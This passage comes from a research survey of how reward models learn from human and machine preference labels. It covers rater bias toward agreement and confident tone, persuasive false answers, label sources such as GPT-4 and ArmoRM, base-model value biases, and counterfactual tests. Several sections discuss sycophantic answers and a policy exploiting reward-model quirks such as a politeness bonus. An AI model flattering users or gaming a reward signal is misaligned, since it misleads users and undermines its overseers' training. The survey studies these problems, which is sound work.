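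Whether an Arena vote against a refusal is a mistake depends on whose standard applies. The voter made a request and voted for the answer that fulfilled it. Movva and colleagues call these votes misaligned and reverse some of them in an attempted repair discussed later. But the voters want something the developer doesn't want the system to provide, which is different from misjudging the answers.

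### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 judged each pair on 23 features chosen in advance, such as which answer was more truthful, better written, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the human choice from all the features at once. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

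No single feature changed an answer's predicted chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%, with the other features held equal. This would be about 12 points on Movva and colleagues' scale, which compares having more of a feature with having less. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. These effects can add up, so an answer ahead on four features worth 6 points each would win about 72% of the time.

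This regression is meant to control for truthfulness, so that the effect of agreement isn't simply due to users being right. However, GPT-4 assigned the truthfulness labels. If it missed errors that the human raters noticed, or labeled responses as more truthful because they sounded confident, the regression will attribute the raters' choices to the wrong feature. The researchers checked the labels by hand and got similar results with labels from Claude 2.

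Agreement can also be the right response, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated cases by whether the user's claim was valid. A language model assessed whether each claim was valid, then rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing what they said. In two checks covering 398 examples, its judgements of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

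The table shows how much more often the chosen answer was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

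Raters prefer agreement overall, but only weakly. Ties were the most common outcome. Excluding them, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of the preference in HH-RLHF comes from cases where the user was right, so raters were correct to choose agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them.

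The Arena column is less reassuring, because voters favoured agreement more when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid than when a factual one was valid. This may be because an Arena voter is usually the person who made the claim, while the HH-RLHF workers were only playing a user. I would not rely heavily on any single cell, since some may contain little more than a hundred comparisons, and a language model judged which moral claims were invalid.

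Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even labels that reward agreement with valid claims may teach a model a broader link between agreement and reward. This would be a fitting error, because the raters would have judged correctly and the reward model would have generalised badly.

### What a regression leaves open

Holding length constant assumes that length has nothing to do with quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) examines human judgements of legal work at different levels of quality. Annotators usually preferred the better work, and about 66% of their advantage over chance was associated with length. Good legal work often has to cover edge cases and draw careful distinctions, which takes more words. Controlling for length could therefore hide much of the annotators' ability to recognise good work, but not controlling for it would reward padding as well.

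Formatting raises the same difficulty. The two answers in an Arena pair usually come from different models, and a model that writes clear headings may also organise its material better or know more. The +19 points could arise because raters like Markdown, because the answers that use it are better, or both. Showing people the same text with and without the formatting would help separate these explanations. Even then, preferring the formatted version might not be a mistake, because headings can make a long answer easier to use.

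Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which features cause people's choices, but note that a model can learn a feature that isn't a cause. In Community Alignment, for example, answers that emphasised sustainability lost heavily, although three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers read the pairs and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to those prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise it everywhere, even in answers to questions about the environment.

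A dataset also can't show whether raters prefer a trait if its paired answers never differ in that trait. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, using a setting that makes output more varied, and the answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values, and these differed more in content. If both answers in every pair were equally confident, the labels would contain no direct evidence of whether raters prefer confidence. A reward model trained on them would still score confident and hesitant answers, but those scores would have to come from related features or from the base model.

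Researchers can call a preference an error only if they can tell which answer was better without relying on the raters' choice. The regressions provide no way to do this for length, Markdown or jokes. For confident tone and persuasive false claims, other researchers have compared people's judgements with the facts.

### Confidence, doubt and factual errors

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for phrases of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", and doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", in four datasets used to train an open reward model. Raters chose plain statements 9% more often than answers with a phrase of certainty, although the researchers had expected them to favour certainty. Raters chose answers expressing doubt least often, 8% less often than answers expressing certainty and 9% less often than plain ones.

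A second experiment helps explain why plain statements did so well. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's reply. The participants relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and just as often when it was a plain "The answer is". When it expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Readers apparently already take a plain statement as confident, so adding "I'm certain" doesn't make them rely on it more.

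The bias against doubt is smaller here than the 14-point penalty in HH-RLHF might suggest. Movva and colleagues' feature combines uncertainty with deflecting the question, and raters have good reason to dislike responses that don't answer the question. Zhou and colleagues counted only particular phrases.

Preferring confident answers may also be sensible when a rater can't check the facts. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine chatbots multiple-choice exam questions, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that expressed doubt. The preference becomes a mistake if confident answers are no longer more accurate, which could happen when a policy is trained to win such comparisons. The label counts alone don't show how often raters rejected a correct answer because it was hedged.

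Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, come closer to showing a mistake by raters, because they asked people about errors instead of preferences. They gave five language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The error rates below exclude answers marked as refusals.

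| Instructed tone | Answers in which crowd workers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, the researchers found more errors in them, but the crowd workers reported fewer. The workers were asked whether the answer was factually wrong, so a preference for confident prose doesn't justify missing those errors. This is the best evidence here that a confident tone leads raters to make mistakes.

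Each of the researchers' rates rests on only roughly 60 answers, because the subset was spread over five versions of the instructions. The researchers were also not neutral, since they were testing their own hypothesis. The hidden instructions changed more than tone, as cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. That probably explains why they contained fewer errors, but not why the crowd workers reported *more* errors in them.

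The workers may not have done much checking. They earned 60 pence per pair, and median pay across the experiments was above £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical worker spent less than three minutes judging two answers for seven kinds of error. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues also showed workers some answers written for a different prompt. The workers correctly marked these as irrelevant but also judged them less factual, although a statement's truth doesn't depend on the question it answers. A poor overall impression apparently influenced their judgement of the facts.

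These mistakes matter for preference labels because people's overall scores only weakly reflect factual errors. Hosking and colleagues had one group mark errors in 900 answers and another group score the same answers from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In the tone experiment, assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. The researchers note that this correlation doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may also sound more assertive.

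### Persuasive false answers

Sharma and colleagues tested whether people choose a convincing falsehood over a correction. They collected 266 misconceptions, from "sound can travel through a vacuum" to "the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational", and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty using Claude 2's estimate of how likely each was to be true. In each case a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One answer agreed persuasively, and the other explained why the user was wrong. Five crowd workers, who were not allowed to look anything up, chose between the two answers.

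People tended to choose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The workers were bystanders with no belief of their own to flatter, so choosing the false answer was a fairly clear error. The result is therefore better evidence about persuasion than about flattery. A user who holds the misconception might choose the truthful answer less often. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports earlier findings that participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

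The researchers deliberately made the contest hard. They instructed a language model to deceive people subtly, and for each misconception they used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 false answers. Ordinary preference pairs rarely contain answers selected this carefully, though a policy trained hard against a reward model might produce similar ones. The answer key is also imperfect. The researchers warn that a few of the supposed misconceptions may be true, and the hardest group includes matters of judgement such as "we are in the midst of a sleep loss epidemic". If such claims are more common among the harder misconceptions, some of the fall in human accuracy is due to flaws in the key rather than mistakes by the raters.

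### Experts, time and tools

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, generated pairs of long factual answers and planted factual errors in one answer from each pair. Three non-expert raters compared every pair. They called 18% of the pairs ties. When they picked a winner, they chose the answer without planted errors 77% of the time, so they preferred the answer with planted errors in about 19% of all judgements. Non-experts do respond to factual accuracy, but a reward model trained on their choices would also learn from many wrong labels.

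Findeis and colleagues tested a fact-checking tool on LLM judges, not on people. When simply asked to pick the better answer, GPT-4o agreed with the answer key 63% of the time. Adding the tool, which split each answer into claims and searched the web for each one, raised this to 81%. With a more detailed prompt that also had it write its own answer first, GPT-4o reached 78% without any search, and the tool then added only two points. Many of the simple judge's errors apparently came from how it compared the answers.

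Something similar may hold for people. Hosking and colleagues found that raters' overall scores tracked errors more closely when they had first gone through a list of possible errors. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people correcting an AI system's suggested labels. Those who spent longer were more accurate overall, but they also changed more labels that had been right. This is only an association, and the task was not choosing between answers, but it suggests that extra time can lead people to see errors that aren't there.

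Crowd workers may also differ from more carefully chosen raters. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowd workers sorted texts into categories and agreed with the study's other human coders less often than language models did. Sorting texts differs from choosing between chatbot answers, so the gap may be a different size for preference labels.

Expertise helps most when a response contains claims that can be checked. A specialist can recognise a wrong drug dose or a false legal citation that a crowd worker would miss. But *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), which studies subjective evaluation, argues that disagreement between experts is not just noise and needs explaining. Two competent lawyers may disagree about how much detail a client needs without either being wrong. Replacing crowd workers with lawyers would change whose taste the labels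 record, but it would not settle that disagreement.

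## Changing the raters, the labels or the base model

Researchers can find out what a reward model's scores depend on by changing one part of its training and keeping the rest the same. They can bring in new raters, take the labels from another source, or start from a different base model.

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) ran an early version of this test on models that answer questions. They fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, on each of three datasets written by crowd workers: science questions (OpenBookQA), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA), and sentence pairs where the model has to decide whether one follows from the other (MNLI). A small number of workers had written most of the examples.

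Adding a label that identified the worker who wrote each example raised BERT's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%, and on MNLI from 82.9% to 84.5%. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could be due to chance. BERT could also learn to identify the writer from the text alone. It did this well for the most productive CommonsenseQA workers and poorly for those in MNLI.

Geva and colleagues then tested the model on questions by workers whose examples it had never seen. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. On the other two datasets, it fell in about half the cases. The new workers might have written harder questions, so the researchers moved 10 to 30% of one worker's questions into the training data and tested the model on the rest. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which wouldn't have happened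 if the questions were just hard, so the model had been relying partly on the habits of particular writers. On MNLI, which has 380 workers and about 400,000 examples, adding a worker's questions to the training data made little difference.

These workers wrote the examples, whereas RLHF raters usually only choose between answers that language models wrote. A reward model therefore has less information for identifying raters, but the prompt may still provide some. In HH-RLHF, LMArena, PRISM and Community Alignment, the person who chose the answer also wrote the prompt. If someone who asks short, blunt questions also likes short, blunt answers, a reward model can learn to match the answer's style to the prompt's without identifying the rater.

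Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, studied people who only label. They gave each annotator an embedding, learned during training, and used it to predict that person's labels. In one of their eight datasets, annotators chose the funnier of two texts, which is close to a preference comparison. With one language model, the embeddings raised accuracy on this dataset from 54.3% to 58.2%. Accuracy rose from 63.0% to 70.0% on a dataset of emotions in online comments, but hardly changed on hate speech. Simply adding the annotator's ID to the text made the predictions worse, unlike in Geva and colleagues' experiments.

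Labels evidently carry information about the person who gave them, especially on matters of taste. A standard reward model doesn't receive the rater's identity, so it can't use most of this information and fits a kind of average across raters (the Borda count, when all pairs are compared equally often).

### Predicting old and new raters

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The larger model agreed with the raters 66.5% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

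Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the InstructGPT reward model had learned the habits of particular raters. They split the raters into five groups, trained a reward model on labels from four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The models predicted the choices of raters who had supplied training labels 72.4% of the time and those of new raters 69.6% of the time. Most of what the models had learned therefore carried over to new raters.

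This drop is much smaller than the one on OpenBookQA, but the new raters weren't very different from the old ones. The researchers had screened and instructed both groups in the same way, so they may well have shared a taste for confident prose. The test is good evidence that the reward model didn't just learn the preferences of individual raters, but it doesn't show whether the model learned the task or what this kind of rater approves of.

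The InstructGPT reward model predicted raters' choices with 72.4% accuracy, which almost equals the raters' 72.6% agreement with each other. A more accurate model might still have been possible, because a model that always predicts the majority's choice can do better than a second rater, who is sometimes in the minority. If every pair were equally difficult, 72.6% agreement would mean that about 84% of raters chose the majority answer each time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), so the best possible accuracy would be about 84%. If raters were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would be 72.6%. The reward model could therefore have been close to the best possible accuracy or more than 11 points below it, and we can't tell which from the agreement figures alone.

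Another check is whether a reward model is calibrated, meaning that when it gives one answer a 73% chance of being chosen over another, raters choose that answer about 73% of the time. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that Anthropic's reward models were very well calibrated when trained only on helpfulness labels. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels were slightly underconfident, so raters chose the favoured answer somewhat more often than predicted.

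Good calibration supports the view that reward models predict approval, but does not prove it. If the two answers appear in random order, a model that gives every pair a 50% chance is also calibrated, although it has learned nothing. Calibration also doesn't measure correctness. In the Sydney example, a well-calibrated reward model gives the wrong answer a 73% chance of being preferred by raters.

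### Individual raters and groups

Community Alignment records which person gave each label, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much raters' tastes differ. They changed their earlier regression so that each rater has their own weight for a feature:

P(rater a chooses A over B) = σ(α + βₐz + γℓ)

As before, z is how much more of the feature there is in answer A, and ℓ is the difference in length. In the model, the raters' weights βₐ follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ. A larger τ means that raters disagree more about the feature.

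Writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points had the largest τ, at 0.42. The next largest was 0.22. If one rater is indifferent between two answers that differ by one standard deviation in this feature, a rater whose weight is 0.42 higher would choose the answer with more paragraphs about 60% of the time.

Movva and colleagues then used up to 16 conversations from each of the more active raters to estimate how much weight that person gave to paragraphs, and predicted their other choices. The predictions improved by a statistically significant but small amount, at most 1.1% on a standard measure of how well they separate chosen from rejected answers. Knowing the rater could help more than this, because they adjusted only one feature. They deliberately chose a formatting feature because a system that adapted to each user's politics could trap people in echo chambers.

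Differences between groups are harder to study, because developers seldom publish who their raters were. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, approached the problem from the other end and compared reward models with the general public. She took 493 questions from American opinion surveys and had seven open reward models score each possible reply. To compare the scores with survey results, she converted them into shares:

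share of reply c = exp(r(q, c)) / Σ exp(r(q, c′))

where q is the question and the sum runs over all its possible replies. She then measured how close these shares were to the answers of 60 demographic groups.

How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, PRISM, the overall match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education.

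I doubt we can learn much about the raters from this. Developers in different places trained these models on different labels, and there is no reason to think they all hired less educated Southerners. The conversion from scores to shares may partly explain the result. If a reward model gives all the replies to a question similar scores, its shares will be nearly equal, and so closest to the answers of whichever group is most evenly divided on that question. Multiplying all of a model's scores by the same positive number also changes the shares without changing which reply it prefers. The seven models also date from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently.

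Elle also added text to the prompt that described the person answering, such as their sex, or told the model to answer as a member of a given group. This changed the scores only slightly and didn't reliably bring them closer to that group's opinions. The scores should change more if a network predicted what different people would think, although these models had never been trained to use such descriptions.

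### Labels from other models

The raters discussed so far have been people, but many current datasets take some or all of their labels from LLM judges. Cui and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, one of the most widely used, by having GPT-4 grade answers from other language models. At least two of the seven reward models in Elle's study, UltraRM and Starling, were trained on GPT-4's judgements. A reward model trained on such labels predicts GPT-4's judgements. It may still reproduce human preferences, because GPT-4's own training included them, but it learns them indirectly, along with any biases GPT-4 has.

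*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compiles about 80,000 preference pairs from public datasets, and several of the highest-ranked open reward models use them. More than two thirds of the pairs come from Magpie, a family of datasets with prompts generated by Llama models. The labels on those pairs come largely from the scores of an earlier reward model, ArmoRM, which learned partly from GPT-4's grades. Only about 7,000 pairs, fewer than one in ten, come from HelpSteer2, which people graded.

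A reward model trained on Skywork therefore mostly learns to imitate another reward model, ArmoRM, rather than human raters. If it gives higher scores to long or confident-sounding answers, we can't conclude that Skywork's raters liked those qualities. The preference could have come from people who gave judgments several steps earlier, from GPT-4, or from an error in fitting ArmoRM.

Labels can strongly affect a reward model, whoever supplies them. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model from a small Llama model on votes from LMArena, where visitors strongly dislike refusals. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, it gave the right answer the highest score only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the choice between refusing and complying was clearest, and retrained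 the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, while its accuracy on the other questions stayed about the same.

The Llama model may well have been able to recognise unsafe answers before training on the Arena votes, but the votes still led the reward model to prefer them. This is evidence against the idea that a good base model will correct its raters, at least where many labels favour the same kind of answer. The voters and the developer wanted different things here, so the result doesn't show how a base model would handle plain factual mistakes.

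### The same labels on different base models

The base model's influence is easiest to see on questions that the labels barely cover. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading open reward models, each built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and computed its score for every possible one-token reply. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and Gemma has about 256,000 of them and Llama about 128,000. Scoring every token let them identify the highest- and lowest-scoring replies exactly, rather than estimate them from a sample.

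The same developer trained two of the models on the same preference data, but built one on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", while the Llama model ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "homosexuals" for the Llama model. The researchers suggest that such words appear in the training data mostly in answers that raters rejected. If so, this is a serious fitting error, because the reward model has learned to mark down the word even though a rater who rejects a hateful answer about a group isn't expressing dislike of the group.

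Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For many of the models, this held after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, and it was clearest when they asked for the *worst* thing ever. A base model learns to give common words a high probability, and some of that tendency may have carried over into the scores.

These ten models give only weak evidence about the base model's influence. On its own, the base model accounted for about 27% of the variation in how similarly the models ranked words. But models with similar positions on RewardBench, the leaderboard they came from, also ranked words similarly, and the base model explained little more once the analysis included leaderboard position. The two explanations are hard to separate because the large Gemma models were all near the top of the leaderboard. The ten models also came from only five developers.

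*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with a dictionary that psychologists compiled. The dictionary sorts words into "agency", the pursuit of individual goals (success, skill, freedom), and "communion", relationships with others (love, family, friendship). The study used 54 wordings of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

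As answers to "the best thing", Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for "the worst thing". The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread) were 0.40 to 0.43. If the two groups were bell curves of equal width, a random draw from the higher one would beat a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a great deal. The difference is easier to see among the top-ranked words, which a policy optimized for high scores would favor. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten best words included five about communion and none about agency, while the Llama-based models' ten best included 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency.

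#### Where the difference comes from

The same pattern appears in the language models themselves, before any reward training. Given the same questions, Llama chat models gave relatively more probability to agency words and Gemma chat models to communion words. The pretrained versions, which had not yet been tuned to follow instructions, also showed this difference, so it can't be due only to the human feedback that Google and Meta used to make their chat models.

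They also compared the language models by treating the difference between them as a reward. This uses the RLHF objective from the beginning of this report, the score minus a penalty for drift. The policy that maximises it satisfies

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + c(x)

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained one and c(x) is a constant for each prompt. Given any two language models, one can therefore work out the reward that would have turned one into the other. With Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the result, words that Llama finds more likely than Gemma does have a high reward.

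The plain formula gives too much weight to tokens that both models would almost never use. Suppose a meaningless token has a probability of 10⁻¹² in one model and 10⁻⁹ in the other. Its log ratio is 6.9, much higher than the 2.1 for a word whose probability rises from 5% to 40%. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the meaningless token a score of almost zero and the word a score of about 0.47.

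With this adjustment, "Freedom" ranked first of about 85,500 tokens in a comparison of small Gemma and Llama chat models, and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models that the researchers tried. The gap generally grew with model size, which is a reason to doubt that better base models will solve the problem.

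#### Training with identical data

In the most direct test, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same labels, settings and number of passes through the data. The labels came from Skywork and a second collection, Unified Feedback, which mixes human and GPT-4 labels. They then compared how the models ranked words about agency and communion.

| Preference pairs used | Base models compared | What happened to the gap |
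| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, 77,000 | Llama and Gemma | Narrowed during the first third of training, then stayed |
| Unified Feedback, 13,000 to 53,000 | Llama and Gemma | Remained, but smaller with more data |
| Unified Feedback, 106,000 | Llama and Gemma | Much reduced |
| Unified Feedback, 106,000 | Qwen and either of the others | Remained |
| More than 630,000 from several sources | Llama and Gemma | Remained large |

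The labels clearly matter. During training on Skywork, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model did the opposite, so the two became more alike. At around 100,000 pairs, the labels had overcome most of this one difference between the two base models. Using Unified Feedback instead of Skywork had little effect.

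Other researchers trained the reward models in the last row, using a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text. This method may also preserve the base model's preferences, so the row doesn't show that 630,000 pairs are too few for ordinary training. Christian and colleagues used LoRA, which might have a similar, though perhaps weaker, effect because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged.

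Preferring "love" to "freedom" isn't a mistake, and few preference pairs can have involved one-word answers to such a question. The experiment shows what reward models prefer when the labels give little guidance, but not that Llama- and Gemma-based models disagree much about ordinary answers. Both kinds do well on RewardBench. The researchers cite earlier work that found the same patterns in longer answers, but those were also answers to unusual prompts.

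This matters more during reinforcement learning than on a test set, because training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, including kinds of answer that no rater has compared. Two developers could buy the same labels, train equally accurate reward models and still push their policies in somewhat different directions, because one reward model started from Llama and the other from Gemma.

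### Features inside a reward model

All of these experiments use a reward model's scores to infer what it has learned. Sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used on preference data, can also break down a network's internal activity into features that a person can interpret. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs, 2024) applied them to a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. To see what a feature did, Riggs removed it from the network's activity and measured the change in the score.

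One feature responded to the phrase "I don't know". Removing the feature raised the score of one answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the score for web addresses and repeated text. Some raised the score for odd reasons. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France increased its score, and so did telling the user "You're right. I'm wrong."

A reader of the post, nostalgebraist, checked two of these against the training labels by counting pairs in which only one answer contained the phrase.

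| Text | Only in the preferred answer | Only in the rejected answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A web address ("https://") | 199 | 940 |
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 |

The raters did tend to reject answers with these phrases. They may have had good reason, since language models of that period often invented web addresses. If nothing else distinguished the answers, the best-fitting penalties would be the log odds, about 1.55 for a web address and 0.33 for "I don't know". The feature for "I don't know" lowered the score by 1.2 in the example above, but Riggs had picked examples where the effect was especially large, so this doesn't prove that the model exaggerated the raters' dislike.

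"Thank you. No problem!" is a different case. As far as Riggs knew, no answer in the training data contained that exchange, though assistants did say "My pleasure" after users thanked them. A rater would probably find it strange for an answer to thank itself. The reward model seems to have learned that polite phrases go with good answers and added a bonus for them wherever they appeared. It behaved like a network that adds up features rather than one that simulates a rater.

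Riggs thought this publicly available reward model was a weak one, and some of its faults may not appear in better ones. He looked only at the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences. Removing the features he found often explained only part of an odd score. He also found features that rewarded correct grammar and staying on topic, which most people would count as quality.

Other work suggests that base models contain features useful for judging the task. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from existing features in a Gemma chat model. The most useful features for telling true statements from false ones included one for "WRONG, untrue remarks" and another for negation or disagreement. This fits the argument that a reward model can learn quality by using what its base model has already learned. But true answers to questions about popular misconceptions often begin by denying something,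 so the negation feature may be detecting how such answers are phrased.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) places a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model so developers can trace each score to a few features. *SAFER* (2025) looks for features related to safety and uses them to choose which training pairs to corrupt or clean up. Both methods could help developers notice a bonus for politeness before a policy learns to exploit it, but someone still has to decide whether a feature is part of quality.

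A reward model can therefore reasonably be called a model of its raters only on answers like those the raters compared, and only if "raters" includes the machines that supplied many of the labels. On those answers, its scores follow the labels closely enough that reversing 1,000 labels can change its behaviour on safety questions. On less familiar answers, its scores can depend on preferences inherited from the base model or on a phrase that happened to appear with good answers. Developers can't predict which answers such a model will score highly just by studying the raters.

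## Tests that edit one feature of an answer

Preference data can't show whether raters like headings or just like the well-organised answers that tend to have them. Researchers can separate the two by adding or removing one feature of an answer and having a reward model score both versions, called a counterfactual pair. If people also compare the two versions, researchers can check whether the model's scores match people's preferences.

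### Why researchers rewrite an answer twice

Removing bold type from an answer doesn't change its words, but making the answer longer, vaguer or more flattering means rewriting it. Researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting and tell it to change nothing else, but it may still correct a typo, smooth out a clumsy sentence or add phrases it tends to use. Any of these changes may also affect the reward model's score.

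*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called RATE. A language model (here GPT-4o) rewrites the original answer to have more of the feature, then rewrites that version to have less of it. The researchers compare the two rewrites with each other and leave out the original.

Suppose a reward model gives the original answer 2.0, adds 0.2 for extra length, and adds 0.5 for the better grammar of any text that GPT-4o has rewritten. The long rewrite scores 2.7, so comparing it with the original would suggest that length adds 0.7. The second rewrite is short again but keeps the better grammar, so it scores 2.5. The difference between the two rewrites is 0.2, the correct value for length.

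The side effects cancel only if both rewrites have the same ones. When the feature is jargon, the first prompt specifies an answer that suits technically proficient readers, and the second specifies one that non-experts can easily understand, so the two versions differ in intended reader as well as vocabulary.

### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues use two measures. For N counterfactual pairs,

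skew = (number of pairs where the version with more of the feature scores higher) / N

miscalibration = (number of pairs where the reward model and the human majority choose different versions) / N

Human skew is the share of pairs where most people choose the version with more of the feature. "Miscalibration" here means disagreement about which version is better and is unrelated to calibration in the previous section.

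Here is an invented set of ten pairs, each with a long (L) and a short (S) version of one answer:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | L | L | L | L | L | L | S | S | S | S |
| Most people | L | L | L | S | S | S | L | S | S | S |

The reward model's skew is 6/10, or 60%, and human skew is 4/10, or 40%. The model's choices differ from people's on pairs 4, 5, 6 and 7, so miscalibration is 40%. If people had instead chosen the long version on pairs 5 to 10, human skew would be 60%, the same as the reward model's, but their choices would differ on eight of the ten pairs. Equal skews therefore don't show that a reward model has learned when people prefer the longer version.

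Skew also doesn't measure the size of each preference. Suppose that on every pair, 65% of raters prefer the version with a list. A reward model that fits them perfectly gives the list version a slightly higher score every time, so its skew is 100%. A majority of three raters would choose the list version on about 72% of pairs. The reward model would look biased and disagree with the majority 28% of the time, despite predicting the raters as well as possible. A high skew is therefore weak evidence that a model exaggerates a preference. But ignoring size can't turn a preference for short answers into a preference for long ones, so a difference in direction is much better evidence that the model departs from people's judgement.

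### People and reward models on the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four open reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, all trained on the Skywork data. For each of five features, they used 100 pairs of answers and collected three human judgements per pair. The prompts for length, structure and jargon were short questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that expressed an opinion, and for vagueness they used questions about research on language processing.

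On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

| Feature | Reward models' skew | Human skew | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structure, such as lists | 89.5% | 89.5% | 13–15% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people's | About 50% | 41% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44%* |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Roughly 10–20%* | Over 50% |

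*Worked out from the averages that the study reports.

The reward models come closest to people on structure. Some of this agreement is expected by chance, because two judges who each chose the structured version 89.5% of the time would disagree on only 19% of pairs even if their choices were unrelated. The instructions also asked participants to pay close attention to formatting, which may have made them value it more. Still, people preferred structured text when the alternative was a rewrite of the same answer, so their taste for structure isn't only a taste for the models that use it. The regressions had left that question open.

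On sycophancy, reward models and human raters have similar overall rates but often disagree about individual pairs. Much of this disagreement may be noise in the human votes. When ties and three-way splits are left out, all three raters agreed on only about 22% of the sycophancy pairs and 16% of the length pairs. Three random votes would agree 25% of the time, or somewhat less if some were ties. Because the majority vote is so close to random, no reward model could reliably predict it.

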